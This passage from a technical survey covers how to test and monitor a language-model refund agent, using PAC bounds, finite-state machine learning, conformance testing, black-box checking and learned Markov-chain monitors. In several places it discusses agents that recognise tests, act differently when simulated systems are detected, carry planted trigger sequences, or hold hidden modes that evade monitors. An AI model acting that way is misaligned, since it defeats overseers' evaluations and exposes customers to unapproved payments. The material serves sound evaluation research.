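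The limit on testing varies between systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the 10^−9 target in 1.32 years. A refund agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, since evaluators can run many simulated conversations at once. Three million conversations without a violation would bound the violation rate at one in a million with 95% confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once simulation makes it practical to run many tests, other doubts become more important, such as whether the simulator and the method for judging answers can be trusted. If a log checker overlooks one type of payment, running more conversations will not correct the error.

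### Independence, distribution and a fixed target

The formula includes one factor of 1 − ε for each example, which is valid only if the examples are independent. If the shop's 3,000 conversations amounted to only 30 independent ones, the bound would be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

The argument also holds under a weaker condition than full independence. Valiant imagines drawing marbles from an urn that holds at most S types in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, there is a probability of at least 1 − 1/h that the types not yet seen make up less than 1/h of the urn. For 50 types and h = 100, this takes about 10,900 draws. What counts as a new type depends on earlier draws, but as long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of finding one. Similarly, an unsafe agent is unlikely to pass the refund test if it has at least an ε chance of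 breaking the rule in each test conversation, whatever happened in the earlier ones. An agent that recognises the test after 50 conversations and behaves well from then on does not meet this condition.

Theorists call PAC learning distribution-free because its guarantee holds for every distribution, but the guarantee does not carry over from one distribution to another. Kearns and Li explain that a learner can safely ignore cases it rarely sees in training only because those cases are equally rare when its error is measured. Suppose the agent always pays without approval when a customer blames a courier strike, which happens in one test conversation in 5,000. The agent has a 55% chance of passing the shop's test. If a real strike then raises the frequency to one conversation in 50, the violation rate rises from 0.02% to 2%.

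If the evaluators knew that no type of conversation would be more than 100 times as common in use as in testing, they could multiply their 0.1% bound by 100 to get a valid but weak guarantee of 10%. They seldom know such a limit. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to convert a test result from one environment to another.

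The target must also stay fixed. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, which takes even more testing. Repairs also change the target. If the evaluators find a violation and rewrite the agent's instructions, their earlier clean conversations came from a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase the failure rate without limit, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the system for a long time afterwards.

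For learning a machine, "fixed" must mean that the same conversation always gets the same label. If the agent's responses vary, no deterministic machine fits all the data. The bound from 3,000 clean conversations still holds under this variation, because it requires only that the probability of violation be stable.

### False labels

A label records whether a conversation contained a violation, and some labels may be wrong. Random errors do limited damage. If the payment log misses half of all violations at random, 3,000 apparently clean conversations still bound the violation rate at 0.2%. Angluin and Laird modelled a process that corrupts each example independently, and Kearns and Li report that for some useful classes of rules, learners can tolerate any rate of random label flips below one half, the point at which labels carry no information.

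Kearns and Li asked what happens if an adversary causes the errors. In their model, each example is corrupted with probability η, and the adversary may put anything in its place. The adversary knows the true rule, the distributions and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that for almost any class of rules, no algorithm can learn to accuracy ε if

η ≥ ε / (1 + ε),

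however many examples it collects.

The proof uses two rules that produce identical data. Suppose a refund agent could be either A or B, both of which pay without approval when a customer shows a forged approval note. Agent A also pays customers who threaten to sue, and agent B also pays customers who pretend to be staff. Forged notes account for 90% of either agent's violations, and its other weakness accounts for 10%. The evaluators want an error below 10%, so they have to find out which agent they have.

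With ε = 0.1, the critical corruption rate is 1/11. Out of 110 records of violations by agent A, 100 are genuine on average: 90 forged notes and ten threats. The adversary fills the other ten with customers who pretend to be staff. Agent B's genuine records are 90 forged notes and ten such impostors, and the adversary adds ten threats. The evaluators therefore see 90 forged notes, ten threats and ten impostors for both agents. The adversary does the same to the records of conversations without violations, so those don't distinguish the agents either. More data would only show the same proportions more exactly.

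Random errors are easier to tolerate because they fall on all cases alike, whereas this adversary puts every error in the few cases that distinguish the two agents. For the shop's target of ε = 0.001, the critical rate is just under 0.1%, or about three corrupted records in 3,000. Kearns and Li also show that finite classes can be learned if the corruption rate is below ε/4, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the corruption rate is Δ below the critical rate, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, a number that rises steeply as Δ shrinks. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the corruption rate as essentially a lower bound on the error that any learner can achieve.

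The evaluators want each label to show what the agent would do with a real customer, but the log records what it did in a test. If the agent behaves differently in tests, an accurate log can still give false labels. Kearns and Li's adversary can corrupt only a random share η of the examples, whereas the agent produces the behaviour in all of them. To apply the theorem, the evaluators would have to assume a limit on how often the agent's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour with real customers, and they cannot establish that limit from the 3,000 conversations.

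## Learning a finite-state machine and testing it exhaustively

A PAC guarantee allows the agent to do anything in a small share of conversations, ε. An older approach tries to eliminate that share by treating the system as a finite-state machine and working out exactly which one it is from inputs and outputs alone. Moore (1956) studied this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. No finite experiment can identify a machine unless the experimenter knows a limit on its number of states. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can respond correctly to the first N and go wrong afterwards. For example, a refund agent that paid anyone who sent a 41st message would pass every test of up to 40 messages.

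A limit on the number of states makes the problem solvable. If two machines with at most n states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) points out that an evaluator can therefore identify the machine by trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs. That takes 2^7 = 128 sequences for four states and two kinds of input, but 10^19 for ten states and ten kinds of input.

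### L* on a small refund agent

Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) introduced L*, a far more efficient algorithm that uses two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one sequence of inputs belongs to the set it is trying to identify, which here contains the sequences after which the agent has paid. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete machine and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the reply includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the machine and the real system differ.

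A simple example is an agent that handles a single $350 refund and receives only two inputs: a request from the customer (r) and an approval from a member of staff (a). The agent ignores an approval that comes before any request, and it pays when an approval follows a request. Because of a fault, it also pays if the customer asks a third time. These rules, which the evaluators don't know, give the agent four states, also unknown to them: "nothing asked", "asked once", "asked twice" and "paid". Once the agent reaches "paid", it stays there.

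The learner keeps an observation table whose rows are histories and whose columns are continuations. An entry is 1 if the agent has paid after the history followed by the continuation, and 0 otherwise. The learner starts with one column, the empty continuation, and tries three histories: no input, r, and a. The agent doesn't pay in any of these cases, so the rows are identical, and the first hypothesis is a machine with one state that never pays.

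An equivalence query then returns the counterexample ra. When the learner adds r and ra to its main rows, it finds an inconsistency. The empty history and r have the same entry, but a further a leads to payment only after r. The learner adds a as a second column, which gives this table:

| History | Paid already? | Paid after a further a? |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 1 |
| ra | 1 | 1 |
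| a | 0 | 0 |
| rr | 0 | 1 |
| raa | 1 | 1 |
| rar | 1 | 1 |

Histories with identical rows count as the same state. The table has three different rows, so the second hypothesis has three states: "nothing asked", "waiting" and "paid". The row for rr matches the row for r, so a second request leaves the machine in "waiting". The hypothesis describes the agent the shop wanted, one that never pays without approval. It also fits all 11 sequences the learner has tried so far, counting the empty one.

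The second hypothesis is also wrong, and the next equivalence query returns the counterexample rrr. The learner adds rr and rrr to the main rows. The rows for r and rr have the same entries, but one more r leads to payment only after rr. The learner therefore adds a third column, for the continuation r, which distinguishes them. The third hypothesis has four states and is correct.

Every counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state, so learning a system with n states takes at most n − 1 counterexamples. If the system is a finite-state machine and every query is answered correctly, L* finds the smallest correct machine in a polynomial number of steps. But the membership queries had produced a model that did not show the agent's fault, and only the reply to an equivalence query corrected the model.

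### Who answers the equivalence query

Evaluators can answer a membership query by running a conversation. Answering an equivalence query about a real agent would require already knowing the right machine, so they have to use tests instead.

Angluin's own substitute was random sampling. The learner draws sequences from some distribution and accepts the hypothesis if its outputs match the system's on all of them. The i-th hypothesis needs (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) samples, the formula Chen and colleagues used for programs. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the three hypotheses above would need about 3,700, 4,400 and 5,100 conversations.

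Sampling gives a PAC guarantee rather than an exact one, so the evaluators can still miss a rare fault. If one customer in 10,000 asks three times before any staff member responds, the faulty agent has about a 64% chance of agreeing with the three-state hypothesis in all 4,400 conversations. The evaluators would then accept a hypothesis in which the agent never pays without approval, and the PAC guarantee would still hold.

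The other substitute is conformance testing, with the hypothesis as the reference model. Vasilevskii and Chow independently devised the classic procedure, the W-method. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes each test as three input sequences joined end to end. The first comes from a set that reaches every state of the hypothesis, the second ranges over every possible sequence of up to e + 1 inputs, and the third comes from a set that tells every pair of states apart. Here e is the number of states the system may have beyond the hypothesis's own. If the system has no more than e extra states and passes every test, it agrees with the hypothesis on all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

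For the three-state hypothesis, the openings are the empty sequence, r and ra, and the closings are the empty sequence and a. With e = 0, the method produces the 11 sequences already in the table, so the faulty agent passes. With e = 1, which allows for one state more than the hypothesis has, it produces 23 sequences, and one of them, r followed by rr, exposes the fault.

### The price of extra states

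Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, give the number of tests as being of the order of

|S|² |I|^(e+1),

where |S| is the number of states in the reference model and |I| the number of inputs. One factor of |S| comes from the openings and the other from the closings. For ten states and ten inputs, and ignoring constant factors, the count grows like this:

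| Extra states allowed (e) | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 10,000,000 |
| 5 | 100,000,000 |

If each conversation took ten seconds and the evaluators ran 100 at a time, the tests in the last row would take nearly four months. Later methods often need fewer tests in practice, but Larrauri and Bloem report that none improves on the W-method in the worst case. The exponential factor comes from the arbitrary sequences in the middle of the tests, which no complete method can leave out.

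A combination lock, an example that goes back to Moore, shows why. Each state of the lock has one right input, which leads to the next state, and any wrong input sends the machine back to the start. Similarly, an agent might make an unapproved payment only after a particular sequence of six messages, and otherwise behave perfectly. With ten kinds of message there are a million possible sequences, and the agent gives no sign when a customer has got the first five messages right. The fault needs only five extra states, one for each message before the last.

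Peled and colleagues prove this. Suppose a machine accepts p different inputs, and a tester has skipped one sequence of n − 1 inputs. A lock with n states that opens only on that sequence would have given the same replies as a harmless machine in every test, so the tester can't rule it out. Any method that always gives the right verdict must therefore take at least on the order of p^(n−1) steps.

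They also call such locks pathological. For almost all machines with randomly drawn transitions, a test of polynomial length finds any error. I expect ordinary programming faults to be harder to find than errors in a random machine but easier than those in a lock. However, someone who plants a secret trigger phrase in an agent is deliberately building a lock.

Evaluators may need to allow for many extra states. Vaandrager and Melse observe that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. If the agent remembers one fact that a ten-state model lacks, such as whether the customer has complained before, it could have ten extra states (e = 10), and the suite would need about 10^13 tests.

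### Fault domains

A fault domain is the set of possible systems against which a test suite is complete. The traditional fault domain is all machines with at most k states. Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that a tester can reach every state of the system through a known opening sequence of inputs followed by at most k further inputs. This limits how far unknown states can be from known ones, rather than how many states there are.

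With ten openings, ten inputs and k = 2, this domain includes machines with up to 1,011 states. The W-method's roughly 100,000 tests for two extra states are complete for all of them, although its inventors had proved this only for machines with up to 12 states. Vaandrager and Melse prove the same for two broader families of methods, Wp and HSI. Their counterexamples show that the smaller suites of three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, can miss faults in this domain.

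The new assumption holds for many ordinary faults. It covers the agent that pays on the third request, because the unknown state, "asked twice", is one input away from "waiting". It covers the six-message lock only if k is at least five. k also has to be small when a system has many inputs. In their 2025 evaluation, Pellen and colleagues could run such suites only up to k = 2 on systems with up to 200 inputs. They conjecture that many of these systems have states more than two inputs away.

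Kocsis and colleagues developed a general construction that extends complete suites to nondeterministic automata, which may move to any of several states on the same input, and to weighted automata, which attach whole-number weights to their moves. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a sequence if at least one possible run accepts it. A tester applying such a suite to a language model must therefore find out whether a payment is possible after a given sequence, and a few runs without a payment don't show that it is impossible.

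### Black-box checking

Evaluators who care about one rule may not need the whole machine. Peled and colleagues combined learning with model checking, the automatic search of a model for behaviour that breaks a rule, in a procedure they called black-box checking. It works as follows:

1. L* produces a hypothesis from membership queries.
2. A model checker searches the hypothesis for a path that breaks the rule.
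3. If there is such a path, the tester runs it on the real system. Either the system breaks the rule too, and the search is over, or the system behaves differently, and the path serves as a counterexample for L*.
4. If there is no such path, the tester runs conformance tests for larger and larger numbers of states, up to the assumed limit n. Any disagreement goes back to L*. If the system passes them all, the tester declares that it obeys the rule.

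If the refund agent pays after rrr, it has broken the rule, however many states it has and however poor the hypothesis was. The verdict "no violation", by contrast, depends on the system having at most n states. If no such limit is known, Peled and colleagues suggest running the procedure for as long as time allows. The tester can then conclude only that either the system is correct or its size and its shortest violation both exceed a bound that depends on the time spent.

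Even a reported violation can depend on the limit on the number of states if the rule concerns endless behaviour. For example, a rule might require that every customer eventually gets an answer. A hypothesis might contain a loop in which the agent keeps asking for the order number, and the tester can send the agent around that loop repeatedly. If the agent is still asking after r rounds, either it will never stop or it has more than r states.

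*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) updated the 2025 evaluation with new experiments on the same 77 models of protocol implementations and controllers. The models break their specifications in 310 known ways. Over 50 repetitions with different random choices, black-box checking found 304 of these violations at least once, and an average of 278 per repetition. For the 118 violations where a comparison was possible, black-box checking needed an average of 4,047 queries to find a violation, compared with 251,733 for the more common practice of learning the full model before checking any rules.

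Black-box checking saves almost no queries when there is no violation to find. On 43 systems that obeyed at least one of their rules, it took an average of 120,833 queries to finish, against 121,945 for ordinary learning. Both figures also leave out testing that a real evaluator would have to do, because the researchers already had the correct models and stopped as soon as a hypothesis matched. An evaluator without the correct model can't tell when that happens and has to decide when to stop testing.

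A crude model can be enough to find faults. In the 2025 version, one controller had 3,966 states, but hypotheses with an average of 29 states exposed violations of five of its 17 rules. Proving that the controller obeyed the other 12 would have required a model with far more states.

Black-box learning has also found faults in a design with a formal security proof. In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024) learned finite-state machines from Sancus, a prototype processor that isolates trusted code from the rest of the system. They compared what an attacker could observe when the trusted code held different secrets. Their tool rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches between the proof and the implementation, and it found new attacks that anyone can rerun on the real system. When the tool finds no attack, its guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the attackers the user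 has specified.

### Machines learned from neural networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers after each. It resembles a finite-state machine, except that the list can take a vast or even infinite number of values. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) adapts black-box checking to such networks, replacing conformance tests with random sampling.

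They generated 30 random machines with up to 30 states and five input symbols, and trained a network to imitate each. They then wrote 138 specifications and looked for sequences that a network accepted but its specification ruled out. Each method had ten minutes per case.

| Method | Cases with a mistake found | Mean time | Mean queries | Mean length of the sequence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling alone | 122 | 92 s | 286,063 | 111 |
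| Learning a full machine, then checking it | 30 | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 7 |
| Learning and checking together | 109 | 21 s | 28,318 | 11 |

Random sampling found the most mistakes, but it used ten times as many queries as the combined method, and its sequences were ten times as long. The combined method's shorter sequences were more useful for diagnosis. In 81 of the 109 cases, the learned machine contained a loop that the researchers could repeat to produce a family of mistakes. For instance, when they repeated the first four symbols of a sequence anywhere from 1 to 100 times, one network wrongly accepted every version.

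If the combined method finds no mistake, then with confidence 1 − γ, the network has at most an ε chance of breaking the specification on a sequence drawn from the sampling distribution. By default, that distribution picks every symbol with equal probability and stops at random. The method may never finish, because there may be no finite-state machine that matches the network exactly.

Today's language models are transformers, which look back over all the text in their context window instead of carrying a fixed list of numbers forward. For agents built on them, Wang and Wei, and also Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, fit models to recorded runs and do not try to identify the agent exactly. That is understandable given the size of the problem. A transformer with a limited window has a finite number of states if it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). But with a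 vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are 10^5,000 possible texts that it might treat differently.

### Which premises a language-model agent can meet

Peled and colleagues explicitly assume a known set of inputs, a reliable reset, a deterministic system and a limit on its number of states. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) describes such assumptions as the gap between passing a finite set of tests and being correct.

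Evaluators can define a finite set of inputs. Pellen and colleagues use an adapter, a program that translates abstract inputs such as "large request" into concrete ones. If the adapter always translates "large request" into the same sentence, the results cover only customers who use that sentence. If it varies the wording, the agent may respond differently to what the model treats as one input, and so no longer look deterministic.

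In most tests, the evaluators can also reset the system by starting a new conversation and restoring the simulated orders and payments to their original state. If the agent keeps memories between conversations, this works only if the evaluators can erase those too. Some learning algorithms work without a reset by using input sequences whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached, but they still need the other premises.

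Determinism is harder to ensure, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Suppose the agent pays without approval in 1% of conversations in which a customer asks twice. A single run of rr will probably end without a payment, and L* will record 0 as the permanent answer for rr. The evaluators would have to repeat that one test about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the payment. They could switch off the randomness if the provider allows it, but they would then be testing a different agent from the one customers use.

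A small limit on the number of states is not credible for an agent that can react to anything earlier in the conversation. Instead of assuming a limit, the shop could restrict the agent. If customers had to choose from ten fixed messages and every conversation ended after six messages from the customer, a million test conversations would cover every possible case. This would work for any deterministic agent with a reliable reset, even one that contained a lock. But customers could no longer explain their problem in their own words, which is most of the reason for using a language model.

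All of these methods also assume that the agent responds in tests as it would in use. Peled and colleagues do not need to state this assumption, because their machines respond only to the listed inputs. If the refund agent can tell the simulated payment system from the real one, that difference is an extra input, which the evaluators have held fixed in every test. Even a suite that was complete for a billion states would then show only how the agent behaves with the simulated system.

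## Model checking a Markov chain learned from an agent's runs

A language-model agent may respond differently to the same message, which rules out most exact methods for learning finite-state machines. A Markov chain allows for this variation, and a model checker can compute how likely the chain is to reach an unsafe state, whereas black-box checking would only look for a path to one. The result depends on the Markov assumption that the agent's next move depends only on the recorded state.

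### From traces to a risk

The evaluators first choose predicates, the true-or-false questions that define the abstract states. For the refund agent, they might reuse the three earlier predicates about the limit, approval and payment. A program answers these questions at each step of each trace, which turns a conversation into a sequence of abstract states such as "large request, not approved, not paid".

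Next, they count the moves between states. Suppose the traces contain 597 moves from that state. In 299, the conversation continues and the state stays the same. In the other 298, the agent refuses or gets approval, either of which we can treat as a safe ending. None of the moves is a payment without approval.

If the evaluators simply divide each count by 597, an unapproved payment gets a probability of zero, as if it were impossible. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small constant α to the count of every possible move. Write n(s,t) for the number of observed moves from state s to state t, n(s) for all observed moves from s, and k(s) for the number of different moves possible from s. The estimate is then

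P̂(s,t) = ( n(s,t) + α ) / ( n(s) + k(s)α ).

With α = 1 and three possible moves, the agent has a 1/600 chance of making an unapproved payment at each step and a 1/2 chance of staying in the same state. The model checker finds the probability x of ever reaching an unapproved payment by solving

x = 1/600 + x/2,

which gives x = 1/300, or about 0.33%. The risk is twice the one-step figure because the agent often gets more than one chance to misbehave. All of it comes from the smoothing, since nobody observed a violation. With α = 0.1, the answer would be about a tenth as large.

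Wang, Wei and colleagues use such a chain to monitor an agent as it works. They released their system as *Pro2Guard* (2025) and renamed it ProbGuard in 2026. At each step, ProbGuard finds the agent's current state and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The chain gives an 86% chance of staying safe, below the 90% threshold, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. It can also be set to stop the agent.

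Experts choose ProbGuard's predicates by hand. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a similar monitor, which turns an agent's raw inputs and outputs into transitions in a state model. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds the states automatically from execution logs, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use a language model to guide the choice of states. This saves work, but an automatic method still can't separate two situations that look the same in the logs.

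### How errors grow over a run

Wang and colleagues call a chain correct if, with confidence 1 − δ, its probability for a property is within ε of the true one. Estimating each move's probability accurately is not enough, because small errors can add up over a run.

The following example adds numbers to one in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020). At each step, a system has a 0.1% chance of ending safely and a 0.1% chance of ending unsafely, and otherwise stays where it is. Its true risk of eventually ending unsafely is 50%. Suppose a learned chain puts the two chances at 0.15% and 0.05%. Each is wrong by only 0.05 percentage points, but the risk calculated from the chain is 25%.

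Bazille and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a quantity they call conditioning. Consider all the states in which it is still open whether the run will reach the unsafe state. Cond is the lowest probability, over those states, that the run settles the question within ℓ steps. If the estimated probabilities of the moves out of each state are wrong by at most η in total, the error in the risk is less than

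ℓη / Cond.

In the example, η = 0.001, ℓ = 1 and Cond = 0.002, so the limit is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25.

Wang and colleagues take their stopping rule from the same work. Let B, the conditioning number, be the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all the sets of states that a property might ask about. They keep collecting traces until every state s in the set S of abstract states satisfies

n(s) ≥ (1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [ 1/4 − ( max |1/2 − n(s,t)/n(s)| − 2ε/3 )² ],

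where the maximum is over the next states t. Apart from the first factor, this is a standard requirement for estimating the probability of a move to within ε. The factor (1.1 B)² covers the growth of errors over a run, with the 1.1 allowing for the smoothing. The slow system above has B = 500, which raises the requirement about 300,000 times.

### Traces needed and traces used

Wang and colleagues calculated how many traces are required for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For household agents, which move steadily through a task, B ranged from 1 to 481 and the required number of traces from 530 to about 100,000. For driving software, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the vehicle stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. There they used a guarantee that covers only the property being monitored instead of many properties at once, which requires 185 to 1,016 traces.

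They used only 30 traces per scenario, so none of their chains has the guarantee. Even with enough traces, an ε of 0.1 is too coarse for the refund agent, because a reported risk of 5% could mean a true risk of 15%.

Any formula for the amount of data needed must depend on the system. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* proves that, for a chain learned from one long run, this amount must depend on how rare the rarest state is and on the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the starting state stops affecting where the chain is. Bazille and colleagues saw the effect of rare states in a model of nine components that fail and get repaired. About 1,400 observed moves were enough to estimate the probability of total failure. They needed 1.9 million to cover every property in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for describing what a system may or must do, because some of those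 properties concern what happens after all nine components have failed. On four models without such rare states, covering all of CTL took only three to eight times as many moves as covering one property.

The broad guarantee also requires knowing in advance which moves have a probability above zero. Bazille and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who designed the system. The refund agent's evaluators don't know this, because they are still trying to find out whether the agent can ever go from "not approved" to "paid".

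The guarantee for a single property doesn't require that knowledge. Bazille and colleagues prove that, without smoothing, the fitted chain's probability of failure equals the share of recorded runs that failed. If the shop's 3,000 conversations contain no violations, the chain's estimate of the overall risk is zero, and evaluators need as many conversations to trust that estimate as they would for a plain failure rate. The chain therefore adds nothing to the estimate of overall risk, but it is useful for other questions, such as how risky the agent's present state is. Those answers depend on the Markov assumption.

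### ProbGuard's results

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. Some versions stopped the agent when the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, and another warned it and let it continue.

| Response to predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
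| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Any monitor can reduce unsafe behaviour by stopping the agent often, so the ratio of unsafe runs to completed tasks, the last two columns, is more informative. Without a monitor, there were 68 unsafe runs for every 100 completed tasks. Abandoning tasks at random would leave that ratio unchanged, but stopping at a threshold of 0.9 reduced it to 25, and warning reduced it to 29. The chains therefore picked out risky runs, even though Wang and colleagues had fitted them to only 30 traces per task. Those traces may also have carried less information than 30 independent ones. The agent ran at temperature 0, where a model always favours its most probable next word, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that repeated runs may not be independent at that setting.

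In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues ran ProbGuard on Baidu's Apollo software in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. At 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds. But the false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, so at 0.7 an alarm could not help an operator distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the threshold and partly to errors in the learned chain.

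Intervening can also take an agent into situations that the original traces did not cover. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *TOWARD SAFE LLM AGENTS* and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated that study yet, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest rating for certainty.

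### A hidden mode

A learned chain can be wrong because it has too little data or because it has the wrong states. Let P be the agent's true probability of reaching an unsafe state from some point in a run, P̂ the fitted chain's probability, and P* the probability that a chain with the same states would give after unlimited data. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ |P̂ − P*| + |P* − P|.

The first term on the right is estimation error and the second is misspecification. Collecting more traces shrinks only the first. The PAC bound also covers only the first, because it is defined under the assumption that the true system is a Markov chain over the chosen states, which makes the second term zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction.

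Suppose the refund agent has two modes for handling a large request, and the log doesn't show which one it is using. In 90% of conversations, at each step it stops safely with probability 0.5 and otherwise continues. In the other 10%, at each step it stops safely with probability 0.1, makes an unapproved payment with probability 0.1 and continues with probability 0.8. Half the conversations in this second mode end in an unapproved payment, so the overall probability of one is 5%.

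An evaluator fits a chain with a single state for "still talking". With unlimited data, the fitted chain has a 56.5% probability of continuing at each step, a 41.3% probability of stopping safely and a 2.2% probability of paying without approval. Unapproved payments make up 5% of its endings, which matches the true overall risk exactly. But the chain returns to the same state after each continuation, so its predicted risk is still 5% however long the conversation has lasted.

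The agent's true risk rises as a conversation continues, because a long conversation is more likely than a short one to be in the dangerous mode. Of all conversations, 0.9 × 0.5⁵ = 2.8% are in the safe mode and continue five times, and 0.1 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3% are in the dangerous mode and do so. Among conversations that get this far, 54% are in the dangerous mode, and half of those dangerous-mode conversations will end badly.

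| Continuations so far | Risk in the chain | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 11% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 5% | 46% |

If the shop used this chain in a monitor with a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would never intervene, because the chain's probability of staying safe is always 0.95. With the true probabilities, it would intervene after two continuations.

Here the evaluator could fix the model by including the number of continuations in the state. Wang and colleagues similarly add a countdown to the state for traffic laws with a deadline. But this leaves less data for each state, and only about 180 of 3,000 conversations would reach five continuations. The evaluator also has to realise that the number of continuations matters.

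Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, avoid both kinds of error by building a chain without observing any runs. They take the probability of each next token directly from the language model, so there is no sampling error. Each state is the whole text so far, so no history is lost. This produces a huge number of states, which they limit by keeping only the most probable tokens at each step and putting everything else into one "other" state. If the tokens they keep cover 90% of the probability at each step, 65% of the total probability ends up in "other" after ten tokens. The method also covers only one prompt at a time and needs the model's token probabilities, which an evaluator who sees only the outputs doesn't have.

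### Testing the Markov assumption

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tries to detect misspecification before anyone relies on a chain. Its software, TraceToChain, groups similar steps into states, fits a smoothed chain and applies two tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how long successful runs take in the chain and in the traces. The other test checks whether a chain based on the last two states would predict the traces better than one based only on the current state. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a closer fit but penalises extra parameters. If the chain fails either test, the evaluator should not use it.

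The memory test was essential. On 15 sets of traces from a process with a two-step memory, the timing test alone rejected none of the chains, while the memory test rejected all of them. On 30 sets from a process with a one-step memory, every chain passed both tests.

TraceToChain also did well on traces it had not been fitted to. For seven simulated agents, it predicted the share of tasks completed by each step to within 5.3 percentage points. But the researchers had generated these traces from Markov chains, with some noise added. The experiment therefore shows that the software can recover a chain when one exists. The paper says the experiment does not prove that working agents behave like Markov chains. The researchers could not run the same test on the public agent data they considered because it lacked suitable step-by-step records.

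A chain with an equally close fit can also be seriously wrong. The one-state chain for the refund agent predicts the share of conversations that have ended safely by each step to within 4.7 points, but it underestimates the risk after five continuations by a factor of five.

A memory test can expose that error if it treats the start of a conversation as part of the history. In 3,000 conversations, the evaluator would expect 30 unapproved payments in the 3,000 first steps (1%) and 120 in the roughly 3,900 later steps (3.1%), a difference too large to be chance. But a chain that distinguished only first steps from later ones would still be wrong, because it would give a risk of 7.5% after any number of continuations. When a chain fails, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests trying richer models, such as hidden Markov models, which include states that nobody observes directly.

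The test works here because the agent stays in one mode for a whole conversation, so its earlier steps help predict its later ones. If it chose a mode afresh at every step, there would be no such pattern to find, but the one-state chain would then be correct.

A mode can also last across several conversations. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks on good days and 50% on bad days, and half of all days are good. Its average success rate is 70%, so five independent runs would all succeed 17% of the time. If all five runs happen on the same day, they all succeed 31% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes checking for such a gap as a sign that repeated runs share a hidden condition. The check would miss the refund agent's dangerous mode because the agent enters or avoids it independently in each conversation.

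None of these tests can detect a mode that never operates while evaluators are collecting data. Suppose the refund agent enters its dangerous mode only when a customer does something that no test customer does. Every recorded conversation then comes from the safe mode, so no test on the traces can distinguish the agent from one without the dangerous mode, however long a memory the test allows for. The one-state chain would describe the test conversations perfectly and, without smoothing, would give an estimated risk of zero. If customers then did this in a tenth of real conversations, one in 20 of all real conversations would end in an unapproved payment.

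## Systems that change while or after they are observed

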